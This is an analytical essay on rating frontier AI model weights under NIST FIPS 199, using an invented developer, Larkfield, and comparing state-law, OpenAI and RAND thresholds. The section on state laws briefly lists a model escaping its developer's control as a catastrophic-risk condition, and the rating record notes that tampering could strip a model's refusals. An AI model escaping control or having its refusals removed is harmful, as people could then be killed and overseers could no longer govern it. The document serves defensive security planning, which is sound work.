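overall level = max(system confidentiality, system integrity, system availability)

Integrity and availability work the same way as confidentiality. The first line includes "low" because NIST allows "not applicable" for an information type but not for a system. Even a server full of public files has passwords and settings that an intruder could misuse.

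Stine and colleagues justify the overall level in the second line by arguing that a failure in one objective usually affects the others. For example, an intruder who steals an administrator's password can then change or delete files. The argument is weaker for weights, because a thief can copy them and leave everything else working. The overall level also doesn't show which objective produced it, so the three separate levels should stay in the record.

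### An invented developer

Larkfield is the illustrative company that earns $10 billion a year, 60 percent of it from one closed model. The company and its figures are invented. It holds four types of information. The ratings of its weights follow the reasoning under "Rating confidentiality" and "Rating integrity and availability".

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
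|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished frontier weights | High | High | Moderate |
| Customer prompts | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Published older weights | Not applicable | Moderate | Low |
| Office records | Low | Low | Low |

Suppose Larkfield treats its whole network as one system. The result is:

- confidentiality = max(high, moderate, not applicable, low) = high
- integrity = max(high, moderate, moderate, low) = high
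- availability = max(moderate, moderate, low, low) = moderate

SC Larkfield = {(confidentiality, HIGH), (integrity, HIGH), (availability, MODERATE)}

The system's overall level is high, and that level applies to everything in it, including the laptop that holds the holiday schedule. Both high ratings are due to the frontier weights alone.

### Giving the weights their own system

Larkfield can avoid this by moving the frontier weights into a separate system. NIST's glossary defines a system's *authorization boundary* as all the components that an authorizing official is to authorize, excluding connected systems that have their own authorization. *Policy*, by the software company Rise8, quotes SP 800-37 in saying that organizations have a lot of freedom in drawing this boundary. The parts of a system are generally under the same direct management.

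The weights system would include the inference servers, which run the model for customers, because each needs the weights in memory to produce an answer. Customer prompts pass through those servers, so they belong to both systems. The prompts don't change the category of the weights system, because no prompt rates higher than the weights on any objective.

| System | What it holds | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Overall |
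|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything together | All four types | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Weights system | Frontier weights, prompts during processing | High | High | Moderate | High |
| Rest of the company | Stored prompts, published weights, office records | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate | Moderate |
| Download server alone | Published older weights | Low | Moderate | Low | Moderate |
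| Office system alone | Office records | Low | Low | Low | Low |

Confidentiality is "not applicable" for the published weights, which are public, but low for the download server, because its administrator passwords must stay secret. Giving the server a separate boundary would do little to reduce its formal requirements, because its overall level is moderate either way. Larkfield might still want one, since it would move a server that faces the public internet out of the system that stores customers' prompts.

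The main saving comes from the office machines. Suppose Larkfield has 6,000 of them, a high-impact machine costs $1,500 a year more to secure than a moderate one, and a second boundary costs $3 million a year in extra staff, equipment and paperwork. The saving is:

6,000 × $1,500 − $3 million = $6 million a year

Using two systems also improves security. In a single system, an intruder who takes over any laptop is already inside the boundary that protects the weights, but with two, the intruder still has to cross from one system to the other.

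The separation has drawbacks that don't appear in the calculation. Researchers can't copy a checkpoint to their own machines for experiments, and a support engineer investigating a customer's complaint may need access to both systems. Larkfield also needs two security plans and two approvals.

### Connections that undo the boundary

Keeping the weights on a separate system only helps if that system is separate in practice. Stine and colleagues tell raters to consider other systems that someone could reach from the one they are rating, and those that depend on its information. Under this rule, some of Larkfield's machines that hold no weights still need a high rating.

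Larkfield's researchers train new models on the research clusters, so the clusters hold checkpoints and belong in the weights system. A cluster used only for published models could stay outside the system, but it would have to be included as soon as someone copied frontier weights to it.

Code repositories are harder to rate, and Larkfield's first list of information types left out source code. The repository holds no weights, but its code runs on the inference servers with full access to the weights. Someone who can add a few lines to the code can send the weights to an outside address or replace them with another file. The integrity of the code therefore rates high, even if its confidentiality is only moderate.

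If the repository stays with the office machines, the high water mark makes that whole system {moderate, high, moderate}, which is high overall, and the saving disappears. Larkfield could instead keep the production code and the servers that build it inside the weights system. Engineers would draft code outside that system, and staff inside it would decide what to accept.

FIPS 199 rates a system by the information on it, so moving information or dependencies off the system can change its rating, but guarding them better in place can't. One could object that this acceptance step is only a safeguard and so shouldn't lower the rating. The objection has some force if the step is automatic, because a change to the outside repository would then reach the weights within minutes and the dependence would be the same as before. It is weaker if the production copy can keep running for weeks without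 the outside one.

The shared network raises the same problem. According to Stine and colleagues, networks, server farms and large storage units have no information types of their own, so they take the high water mark of the systems they support. A backup service that collects nightly copies from both of Larkfield's systems would be high for confidentiality and integrity. Larkfield would have to run it as a high-impact system or set up a second backup service for the office system.

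Some traffic across the boundary isn't a problem, such as the model's answers, which go from the weights system to customers all day but don't contain the weights. Stine and colleagues discuss data that moves from one agency's high-impact system to another's moderate-impact system. They advise both agencies to examine the connection and consider extra controls or a different way to share the information. A company can do the same with its own systems. If a testing team on the moderate side asks for a copy of the weights, Larkfield can let the team send questions to the model instead.

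If one of Larkfield's customers is a federal agency, the agency's data also constrains the boundary. FedRAMP wrote in its older boundary guidance that the boundary accounts for all federal information, data and metadata that flow through a cloud service. For Larkfield, this would cover both the inference servers and its prompt storage.

### Keys and password files

An encryption key is usually 32 bytes long and has no value of its own, but a thief can use it to turn a stolen encrypted backup into a usable model. Rating the key as an ordinary small file would leave the easiest route to the weights with the weakest protection.

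NIST therefore requires organizations to protect system information, such as password files, routing tables and key management data, at a level that matches the most sensitive or critical user information on the system. In Larkfield's weights system, this gives keys and password files the same rating as the weights, {high, high, moderate}. Integrity matters because someone who can edit the access list can add themselves to it. Availability matters because a backup is unusable if its only key is lost.

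The rule covers all such files on the system, whatever they give access to. A password that unlocks only a printer in the weights system would still get a high rating, which is a little wasteful but saves the raters from tracing what each password could lead to.

This affects the boundary as well. Many companies have one login service for all their staff. If Larkfield's is part of the office system but also controls access to the weights system, someone who takes it over can enter the weights system with a valid account. The raters would have to rate the login service high, and the rest of the office system with it. Larkfield would probably do better to give the weights system its own accounts.

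The computers of the people who administer the weights system belong inside for the same reason. If 500 of the 6,000 office machines move inside, the annual saving falls to 5,500 × $1,500 − $3 million, or $5.25 million.

Because encryption is a safeguard, it doesn't lower the rating of the weights themselves, and the encrypted backup stays high for confidentiality.

### Aggregation and other adjustments

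The high water mark can be too low if a collection is more sensitive than any item in it. Stine and colleagues note that a large quantity of one type of information can reveal patterns and plans, and that a mixture of harmless-looking types can have a similar effect. They suggest explaining the combination in writing, along with the objective it affects and the new level.

A single question in Larkfield's store of prompts reveals little, but a year of questions from a customer's lawyers, engineers and finance staff could reveal a merger or an unreleased product. Larkfield's raters keep confidentiality at moderate because the likely harm is commercial or a loss of privacy. If the company later sells to a police force, the prompts could contain the names of informants, and confidentiality would have to be rated high. The company's whole system would then become high-impact unless Larkfield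 kept the police prompts in a separate system.

The archive of stored answers raises a problem specific to AI. A single answer is nearly worthless to a rival, but a rival could train an imitation of the model on many millions of them. The raters can keep the archive's confidentiality rating at moderate if the imitation would only cost Larkfield sales. If tests suggest the imitation would also gain the model's dangerous abilities, the archive needs the same confidentiality level as the weights.

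Stine and colleagues also allow a higher level for reasons unrelated to the information, such as a system's public visibility, the number of other systems that rely on it, or the cost of replacing it. The recovery times in the business impact analysis can indicate such a reason.

Suppose Larkfield's sales staff have promised customers a recovery time of six hours. The raters should ask why. If they were matching a competitor's promise, availability can stay at moderate, with a note in the record. If a hospital uses the model to sort emergency cases, availability should be raised to high. This wouldn't change the weights system's overall level, which is already high, but it would change what the engineers need to prepare for.

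### The completed record

The power plant record that Stine and colleagues provide as a model has the system's name, its purpose, the information types and a short reason for each change of level. A letter before the slash is the starting level and a letter after it is the final one. An invented record for Larkfield's weights system could look like this:

**System name:** Larkfield frontier model system, LF-01

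**Business and mission supported:** Trains the company's main model and runs it for customers. The model brings in about 60 percent of revenue.

| Information type | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpublished frontier weights (new type; starting levels from Research and Development) | **L / H.** Without its hosted safeguards, the model can help people with basic training make a known weapon. Loss of life is a realistic result. | **M / H.** A hidden change would reach every customer, and removing refusals could allow lethal misuse. | **L / M.** Short outages cost little, and many servers hold working copies. Losing all of them would delay sales for months. |
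| Customer prompts during processing (new type; levels set from FIPS 199) | **M.** Disclosure could seriously harm customers' business or privacy. | **M.** Altered prompts would produce wrong answers. | **M.** Customers can't work with the model without them. |
| Production source code (System Development) | **L / M.** The code is an unpublished trade secret. | **M / H.** The code runs with full access to the weights. | **L / M.** The service can't restart without it. |
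| Keys, password files and access rules (starting levels from the system minimum) | **L / H.** They open the weights. | **L / H.** An intruder could grant themselves access. | **L / M.** Losing a key could make a backup useless. |
| **System category** | **High** | **High** | **Moderate** |

**Overall impact:** High

The System Development catalog entry was rejected for the weights because its low confidentiality level assumes that users receive the information anyway. The Catastrophic Defense entry was rejected because the model is a general product, not a countermeasure.

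**Connections:** Customer interface, outside code repository, testing team's question interface.

**Approved by:** Chief operating officer, as authorizing official, with the date and the model version tested.

The starting levels for the weights come from the closest entry in the catalog, to show how far the raters moved from them. Someone who disagrees with the high confidentiality level can see that it depends on the claim about the known weapon.

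The record becomes part of the security plan. *Developing Security, Privacy, and Cybersecurity Supply Chain Risk Management Plans for Systems* (Licata, McWhite and colleagues, 2026) replaced NIST's 2006 guide to writing such plans. NIST's 2025 draft, *Developing Security, Privacy, and C-SCRM Plans for Systems*, recommended including the information types, their levels, the justification for each adjustment, and diagrams that show where data is created and where it crosses the main internal boundaries. For Larkfield, drawing such a diagram would probably have exposed the missing source code earlier.

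A diagram of where the weights are would also help a thief. Stine and colleagues count documentation that affects access to a system as part of its security information. In the 2025 draft, NIST allowed organizations to redact details such as network addresses. Larkfield should keep the full record inside the weights system and give other staff a shorter version.

### When to review the category

Stine and colleagues want a first categorization early in a system's development. For a training run, that means before the run starts, because the first useful checkpoint may exist long before anyone has tested the finished model. Larkfield would rate the model it expects to get and correct the rating afterwards.

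After that, they ask for a review at least every three years or after a significant change. If Larkfield releases a new model every four months, it could release nine models between two scheduled reviews. The "significant change" condition is supposed to prompt reviews in between, but NIST wrote the phrase for systems in general, and a security officer might not count a biology test result as a change to a computer system.

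The following triggers are proposals. None of them comes from NIST.

| Proposed trigger | What the raters should recheck |
|---|---|
| A test shows a new dangerous ability, or comes close to a threshold | Confidentiality of that model and of its late checkpoints |
| A training run starts or ends | Whether the new weights are in the right system, and whether only one copy exists |
| The company publishes a model's weights | Confidentiality of that version, and of unpublished versions of the same model |
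| A customer starts using the model where an error or outage could kill | Integrity and availability |
| A copy goes to a new data center, partner or government tester | The boundary, and who is responsible for the copy |
| A person, program or AI agent gets a new way to read the weights or change production code | Connections and keys |
| A public model matches the company's model on the abilities behind the high rating | Whether confidentiality can go down |

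In its 2025 draft, NIST listed life cycle milestones and gate reviews among the times to check a plan. Most developers already have such a gate, because somebody has to decide whether to release a model. Reviewing the security category at that meeting would take little extra time. The test team also needs a clear duty to report results to the raters, who may not otherwise hear about them. NIST recommended keeping a log of each reviewer's name and role, the date and the feedback. People could use this log to check later whether anyone had acted on a trigger.

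Larkfield should raise a level quickly and take longer to lower one. If a test result turns out to be a false alarm, Larkfield has spent some money on a few weeks of extra protection, but if it lowers a level too early and someone steals the weights, it can't undo the theft.

Lowering one model's rating may not lower the system's rating. When Larkfield publishes its current model, the weights system stays rated high as long as it also holds the unpublished successor. A cluster that used to hold frontier weights keeps its high rating until the checkpoints, temporary files and backups have actually been erased. NIST covers erasing storage media in a separate guideline, SP 800-88, and announced the guideline's second revision in the April 2026 forum slides.

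### Common mistakes

**Drawing a boundary to escape a rating.** Suppose a manager at Larkfield calls the research cluster a "development environment", gives it its own boundary and rates it moderate because customers never use it. The cluster still holds checkpoints of the frontier model, so the label doesn't change the rating it needs. Raters can catch this by asking whether someone who fully controlled the lower-rated system could copy or change the weights. If so, the boundary is in the wrong place. Stine and colleagues recommend a formal, agency-wide process for validating categories, which makes this harder to hide because someone outside the team compares similar systems.

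One mistake is to count likelihood as impact. A record might give the reason for a moderate rating as "the cluster has no internet connection and all staff have passed background checks". These facts make a theft less likely, but they don't reduce the harm it would cause. The same mistake can also push a rating up. "Foreign intelligence services are targeting us" is a good reason for stronger controls, but it doesn't make the weights of a weak model more dangerous. Both statements belong in the risk assessment.

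If Larkfield rated everything high, it would spend the same effort on the holiday schedule as on the weights, leaving the security team less time for the machines that matter. Stine and colleagues warn that such mistakes add up across an organization. Staff who need three approvals to share a lunch menu will also look for ways around the rules, and some will use the same workarounds for sensitive material. Rating everything high is still attractive because it looks safe and nobody gets blamed for it.

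A single high-impact system can still be right for a small company. With the invented costs above, a second boundary pays for itself only if the company has at least 2,000 office machines ($3 million ÷ $1,500). A startup with 200 machines would spend $3 million on splitting its network to save $300,000. Its raters should still record separate levels for each information type, so that the company knows what to move out first when it grows.

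## Whether a high rating captures catastrophic misuse

Larkfield's raters set confidentiality at high because a thief could use the weights to help make a weapon, and a single death is enough for that level. The weapon could kill thousands of people, but the rating would be the same. Whether this is a flaw depends on how much information a rating is supposed to give.

### Why high may be enough

FIPS 199 defines high impact as a "severe or catastrophic adverse effect" and gives loss of life as an example. The definition has no upper limit, so it covers an attack that kills 100,000 people and anything worse.

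The rating also has the narrow purpose of choosing among three control baselines. If NIST added a fourth level without writing a fourth baseline, the weights would get a higher rating but the same controls.

A finer scale would also need evidence that raters don't have. To rate weights above high, a rater would have to estimate how many people an attacker might kill with the model's help. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues did not settle whether models from mid-2025 helped novices at all. A rater with a developer's test results can defend the claim that deaths are a realistic outcome, but would struggle to defend an estimate of 50 deaths or of 5,000.

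### What the label leaves out

A hospital's system for medication orders can also rate high, because a corrupted dose could kill a patient. It then starts from the same baseline as weights that could assist mass killing. This matters when someone has to decide how much more than the baseline to spend. The benefit of an extra security measure is roughly:

deaths avoided per year = drop in the yearly chance of a breach × expected deaths per breach

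Suppose a security measure lowers the yearly chance of a breach from 3 percent to 1 percent at both the hospital and the AI company. If a breach at the hospital would kill five patients on average, the measure prevents 0.1 deaths a year there. If one in 50 thefts of weights led to an attack that killed 100,000 people, a theft would cause 2,000 deaths on average, and the measure would prevent 40 deaths a year. It would prevent 400 times as many deaths at the AI company, but the two ratings are identical. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones for weights.

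The scale also does little to account for whether anyone can stop the harm. NIST mentions duration only in its examples of damage to an organization's mission. A hospital can end the danger by restoring its records, but a developer can't recall stolen weights.

A FIPS 199 rating also doesn't indicate who might attack. Most hospitals mainly have to worry about criminals who want money and will often move on to an easier target. Frontier weights could attract a foreign intelligence service willing to spend years on one company. Because the rating leaves out likelihood, a company can't tell from it alone whether its baseline would stop its most likely attackers.

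The FIPS 199 scale may stop at "high" partly because NIST excluded classified information, which includes many of the secrets that could do the country the most damage. A private developer's weights normally aren't classified, so even the most dangerous ones are rated on a scale that didn't have to distinguish among the very worst cases.

### Where other thresholds begin

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (SP 800-30 Revision 1, 2012), which is used at a later step, has five levels of impact, from very low to very high, compared with three in FIPS 199. Its definition of "high" is almost word for word the one in FIPS 199. "Very high" is for events that could be expected to have "multiple severe or catastrophic adverse effects". All five levels count effects on other organizations and the nation, so an assessor doesn't have to argue about whose harm counts.

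California and New York have put numbers on catastrophe. The text of California's law, SB 53, is available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an unofficial copy. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's work on a frontier model will materially contribute to one of two outcomes. One is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, and the other is more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. The harm has to come from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

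- gives expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carries out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- escapes the control of its developer or user

Lawmakers gave New York's RAISE Act the same definition when they amended it through the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The governor signed the amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027.

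OpenAI sets a much higher bar. Its *Preparedness Framework*, the April 2025 version of its policy on dangerous capabilities, defines "severe harm" as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI says it chose a high bar so that the most severe risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safety measures also address lesser harms. In May, OpenAI (2026) said this framework "remains the foundation" of how it manages the most serious risks.

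| Threshold | Harm to people | Harm to money or property | Other conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPS 199, high | One death or serious life-threatening injury | "Major" loss or damage, no figure | Follows a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability |
| SP 800-30, high | Same as FIPS 199 | Same as FIPS 199 | Explicitly includes other organizations and the nation |
| SP 800-30, very high | "Multiple" severe or catastrophic effects, no figure | "Multiple" severe or catastrophic effects, no figure | Explicitly includes other organizations and the nation |
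| California's SB 53, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | A single incident involving one of three kinds of model behavior |
| New York's RAISE Act, catastrophic risk | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 |
| OpenAI, severe harm | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions | None in the definition |

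NIST's levels describe the effect of a security failure, the state laws define a risk that developers have to manage, and OpenAI defines the harm its policy mainly aims to prevent. Although these purposes differ, FIPS 199 has the lowest threshold for deaths. If an attacker used stolen weights to make a nerve agent that killed 30 people, the harm would be high under FIPS 199 but below the casualty figure in both state laws and far below OpenAI's. A rater who replaced the FIPS 199 test with OpenAI's definition could underrate weights that might help kill several hundred people. The FIPS 199 test for high therefore works well for placing dangerous weights in the top level, but it doesn't distinguish among the weights in that level.

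The extra level in SP 800-30 is of limited help because NIST doesn't explain what "multiple" means. A hospital outage that kills two patients arguably has multiple catastrophic effects, so an assessor could rate both the hospital and the weights very high. NIST also offers scores of 8 for high and 10 for very high, but anyone who treated these as measurements would conclude that mass killing is only a quarter worse than one death.

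The state figures are clearer, but lawmakers seem to have reached them by negotiation. An early draft of SB 53 that a California State Assembly committee analyzed had a threshold of more than 100 people. New York also started with 100 deaths, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). California's Department of Technology must recommend updates each year to definitions such as "frontier model", but it isn't required to review the casualty figure. A rater can use 50 as a public reference point, but shouldn't treat it as a scientific boundary.

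### What the state definitions would miss after a theft

Both state laws cover risks from "storage" of a model, so weak security at a data center can count. The weapons condition also fits stolen weights well, but the cyberattack condition fits them less well because it covers only attacks without meaningful human oversight. If a thief used a stolen model to attack a hospital network and directed each step, the attack might not count as a catastrophic risk. FIPS 199 has no such condition, so a rater could count any resulting deaths no matter who directed the attack.

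The laws also exclude risks from information that is publicly accessible in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model (a broad, general-purpose AI model). A developer could therefore discount a weapon recipe that is already in textbooks, but not one that is public only because an open-weight foundation model can produce it.

A theft can also trigger a separate duty to report. California and New York both define a "critical safety incident" to include unauthorized access to weights, or their modification or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury. One injury is enough, and it doesn't have to be life-threatening, so this threshold is even lower than high impact under FIPS 199. On a literal reading, though, a developer that discovers a theft before anyone is hurt has nothing to report under this part of the definition, although that is when a warning could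 help most. California requires a report within 15 days of the developer discovering the incident, and New York requires one within 72 hours. Both shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury.

A FIPS 199 rating has the advantage that the organization assigns it before any theft, but the state laws use a figure that someone outside the company can check.

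### Marking the worst cases within high

Federal rules offer a few ways to separate systems rated high. One is impact-level prioritization, RA-2(1), an optional addition to the categorization control in NIST SP 800-53. An organization that uses it divides an impact level into smaller groups. For high-impact systems, NIST suggests the names low-high, moderate-high and high-high. An agency with 40 high-impact systems could use these groups to decide which get attention first.

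NIST didn't include RA-2(1) in any of the three baselines, so organizations have to choose it. NIST also gives no test for sorting systems into the smaller groups. One agency might reserve "high-high" for systems whose failure could kill thousands, while another might use it for the systems its director worries about most. The method is less useful to Larkfield than to a large agency, because the weights are Larkfield's only high-impact system and there are no others to rank them against.

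The high value asset program is more specific. In a 2018 memorandum, M-19-03, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) told agencies that they could designate information or a system as a high value asset for any of these reasons:

- It is of high value to the government or its adversaries.
- The agency couldn't perform its most essential functions on time without it.
- It serves a critical function in keeping civilian agencies as a whole secure.

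An agency could easily show that the first reason applies to its own copy of a closed frontier model. Unlike FIPS 199, that reason takes account of what an adversary wants. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency has published an overlay of extra controls for these assets, so the designation can also change what an agency has to do.

However, the high value asset program covers federal agencies, so if an agency and a developer each held a copy of the same weights, only the agency's copy could be designated as one. SP 800-30 lists the identification of high value assets among the things an assessor should consider when judging impact, but its impact scale has no separate level for them.

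The simplest remedy is in FIPS 199, which allows agencies to develop "additional security designators" at their discretion. An agency could add a "mass harm" designator to the confidentiality rating of some weights and define it in its own policy. A developer that follows the standard voluntarily could do the same. The designator could apply, for example, when tests show that a model gives expert-level help with a weapon that could realistically kill more than 50 people. The 50-person threshold would come from the state laws, but the rest of the definition would be new.

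A designator like this adds no controls. It mainly keeps readers from treating the weights as just another high-impact file, and the organization would still have to decide what the designator requires.

### RAND's levels and the attacker

In *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report from the nonprofit research organization RAND, Sella Nevo and colleagues defined five security levels by the kind of attack a system could probably withstand.

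| Security level | Attackers it should probably stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers who take easy opportunities | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state-level cyber organizations in their standard operations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
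| 5 | The most capable of these organizations, in their top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A RAND level describes the defenses around the weights, while a FIPS 199 rating describes the harm that would follow if those defenses failed. High-impact weights can therefore sit behind level 2 defenses. A board of directors would need both measures to know who could steal the weights and how much harm a theft could cause.

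RAND's latest update, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), keeps these levels and extends them to the techniques and design knowledge that improve AI systems. It identifies 44 ways an attacker could obtain such knowledge. A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but this knowledge also exists in documents, conversations and people's memories. Experts consulted for the report thought human intelligence operations against staff were highly feasible even for the weakest attackers.

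The new levels for insights build on the levels for weights, and a company can aim for a different level for each. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of a company that aims for level 4 for its weights and level 2 for its insights because it thinks the weights are more likely to be targeted. The update also matters to a FIPS 199 rater because Larkfield's record lists its production code only as an ordinary trade secret. If the code contains a technique that would let a rival train a comparable model much more cheaply, the raters should reconsider whether moderate confidentiality is enough. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that better algorithms halved the computing needed for a given level of language model performance about every eight months from 2012 to 2023.

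Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call RAND's framework "descriptive rather than prescriptive" and leave it to others to judge which level a particular asset needs against particular adversaries. A company could therefore cite the framework accurately while choosing a level far too low for its model. RAND also warns that some measures at levels 4 and 5 might be impossible without government help.

A rater could connect the two scales with a rule. If weights are high-impact only because a leak would ruin the company financially, level 3 might be a reasonable minimum, since criminals and disgruntled employees are the obvious concern. If the weights could help someone commit mass murder, level 4 would be easier to justify, because a state might steal them and lose control of its copy. This rule is a proposal that comes from neither RAND nor NIST. Under it, a company would at least have to explain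 why it expected one kind of attacker and not another.

### The reply that risk assessment does the rest

Defenders of FIPS 199 can answer most of these criticisms by saying that categorization only sets a starting point, and that organizations consider threats later, in the risk assessment. Ron Ross, who led the group behind SP 800-30, said in a NIST announcement that "we cannot protect everything we own or manage to the highest degree" and that risk assessments show managers where to focus. On this view, it doesn't matter much that a hospital and an AI developer start from the same baseline, because the developer's assessment should lead it to add more controls.

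SP 800-30 covers much of what the rating leaves out. Using it, an assessor can consider an adversary's capability, intent and choice of targets. NIST's examples of harm include loss of life and harm to national security. Its template for recording harms has a column for the "maximum impact", which suits an event with a small chance of a terrible result.

The assessor scores how likely someone is to attempt an attack and how likely the attempt is to cause harm, then looks up the combination in a table to get an overall likelihood. A second table combines that likelihood with the level of impact to give the level of risk. NIST's numerical ranges are 0 to 4 for very low likelihood, 5 to 20 for low and 21 to 79 for moderate. NIST calls these scores and not strict probabilities, but many people would probably read them as percentages, and the invented cases below assume an assessor who does. In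 each case, an attempt is highly likely.

| Event | Chance that an attempt leads to the deaths | Overall likelihood | Impact | Level of risk | Average deaths per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware at a hospital kills one patient | 25 percent (moderate) | Moderate | High | Moderate | 0.25 |
| Thieves take weights and an attack kills 1,000 people | 10 percent (low) | Moderate | Very high | High | 100 |
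| The same theft, with a smaller chance of an attack | 2 percent (very low) | Low | Very high | Moderate | 20 |

The second row supports the defenders. On FIPS 199's three-level scale, the theft would have a high impact, but NIST's table would give only a moderate risk. The extra impact level raises the risk to high and separates the weights from the hospital.

The third row, however, shows that the method loses information at the top of the scale, much as FIPS 199 does. An assessor who puts the chance of an attack at 2 percent instead of 10 percent gets a moderate risk, the same as for the hospital, although the average number of deaths is 80 times greater. If the attack killed 100,000 people, the average would be 8,000 times greater than the hospital's, and the risk would still be moderate.

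NIST allows organizations to adapt these tables, so an assessor could add levels with casualty figures or record the average number of deaths. The defenders are right that the process leaves room for a good assessment, but an organization could follow NIST's example tables exactly and still miss the difference the critics care about.

### When the developer assesses itself

Whether the reply works in practice also depends on who does the assessment. A federal agency has some outside scrutiny because it reports to OMB, and in SP 800-30 NIST expects inspectors general and auditors to consider how the agency applied the guidance to its mission and conditions. A developer that follows the same guidance voluntarily has no inspector general. NIST sets no specific requirements for an assessment's rigor or level of detail and gives organizations "maximum flexibility" in how they conduct one. It also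 warns that assessments are often imprecise and depend on the quality of the data and the skill of the assessors.

An assessor at Larkfield could use this freedom to reach almost any result. NIST lets assessors treat a threat as not applicable if they have information that no adversary is expected to carry it out. Larkfield could decide that no foreign intelligence service is interested in it and leave state theft out of the assessment. It could list a theft as "loss of intellectual property," one of NIST's examples, and count only its own lost sales. It could also choose 2 percent over 10 percent in the table above, and an outsider could not easily prove that choice wrong.

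Even an honest company has a strong incentive to do so. In the earlier example, a leak would cost Larkfield about $1 billion in sales, so a measure that lowers the yearly chance of theft by two percentage points is worth about $20 million a year to the company. If a theft would cause 2,000 deaths on average, the same measure would save 40 lives a year. At $10 million per life, which is close to the figures US regulators use, this is worth $400 million a year to the public. A company that counted only its own losses would reject the measure if it cost $50 million a year, even though the public benefit would far exceed that cost.

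The state laws limit this freedom somewhat. Large developers must publish a framework that describes how they define and assess their capability thresholds, how they use third parties and how they secure unreleased weights. They must explain material changes within 30 days. They also must not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. The framework must also describe how the developer incorporates national standards, so a developer could cite FIPS 199, but neither law requires a FIPS 199 rating.

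New York can fine a large developer that breaks its own framework up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The $3 million maximum equals one year's cost of Larkfield's second system boundary and is 0.03 percent of the company's revenue. A developer is not fined for having a weak framework, so a cautious lawyer might advise Larkfield to promise very little.

OpenAI's framework shows why the wording matters. The online commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* approved of the general direction of its security controls but argued that the principles were too broad for anyone to evaluate the level of security, and that the framework lacked accountability. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of a line saying that OpenAI may adjust its own requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Such a clause may be reasonable,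 since one careful company can't remove a danger that another has already released. But a competitor's carelessness wouldn't necessarily change the harm from a theft of OpenAI's weights, so it shouldn't by itself change a FIPS 199 rating.

The defenders' reply is therefore fairly convincing for an agency with independent auditors, but much weaker for a developer that chooses its own scale, scores and acceptable risk. The starting point matters more for that developer because nobody may require it to go further. High is still a better starting point than moderate, and the low threshold for a high rating makes it harder for the developer to justify a lower one.

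Larkfield could make its record more useful by replacing "high" with a longer entry: "HIGH, mass harm: more than 50 deaths are realistic after a theft. Defenses should withstand a state intelligence service." An outside reviewer could check the first sentence against the model's test results and the second against the company's defenses. If Larkfield disagreed with either, it would have to explain why in writing.

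## What the high baseline would require of an AI developer

However Larkfield words its record, a high rating formally selects a list of security controls. In FIPS 200, NIST tells agencies to start from the baseline that matches a system's overall impact level. Larkfield's weights system, rated {high, high, moderate}, therefore gets the high baseline.

An agency must use every control in its baseline unless NIST's tailoring guidance allows an exception. Officials must approve the exceptions, and the security plan must list the resulting controls. Agencies must also use the most current version of SP 800-53, and they have up to a year to comply when NIST changes it. These rules do not bind a company that adopts the standard voluntarily, but rating its weights high accomplishes little if the company then ignores the baseline.

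A system falls under the high baseline if any one of its three security objectives is rated high. With three possible levels for each objective, there are 27 possible categories, of which one (all low) leads to the low baseline, seven to moderate and 19 to high. A system rated {high, low, low} starts from the same list of controls as one rated {high, high, high}.

### How many controls each baseline has

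The lists are in NIST's *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53B, 2020), which has one table for each family of controls, such as access control (AC) or physical protection (PE). Each entry is a control or an enhancement, which strengthens a control. AC-6(3), for example, is the third enhancement of the sixth control in the access control family.

Counting both kinds of entry, as NIST's tables stood after corrections in December 2020, gives these numbers:

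| Family | Low | Moderate | High | Added from moderate to high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access control | 11 | 39 | 46 | 7 |
| Audit and accountability | 10 | 16 | 25 | 9 |
| Configuration management | 9 | 24 | 32 | 8 |
| Contingency planning | 6 | 23 | 35 | 12 |
| Incident response | 7 | 13 | 18 | 5 |
| Personnel security | 9 | 9 | 10 | 1 |
| Physical and environmental protection | 10 | 18 | 25 | 7 |
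| System and services acquisition | 9 | 17 | 21 | 4 |
| All families, including those not shown | 149 | 287 | 370 | 83 |

The moderate baseline already covers most of the basic security measures. Even a low-impact system needs multi-factor login. The moderate baseline also requires an organization to encrypt stored information, give staff only the access they need, block network traffic by default and allow only approved software to run. Larkfield would have to do all of this even if it rated its weights moderate.

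The 83 additions in the high baseline don't match the main worry about weights, which is theft, very well. Contingency planning grows the most, but it deals with recovering from disruptions and does little to prevent theft. Personnel security gains one entry, although an employee with legitimate access may have the easiest route to the files.

NIST also lists the controls that support only one security objective. Of the entries that appear only in the high baseline, 15 support availability alone. They include all 12 additions in contingency planning, plus backup power, fire suppression and automatic protection against water damage. Only two support confidentiality alone, and both concern erasing storage media. These counts somewhat understate how much the high baseline protects confidentiality, because most of the other additions support more than one objective. Closer monitoring of accounts,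 for instance, helps against both theft and tampering.

### Attackers the baselines leave out

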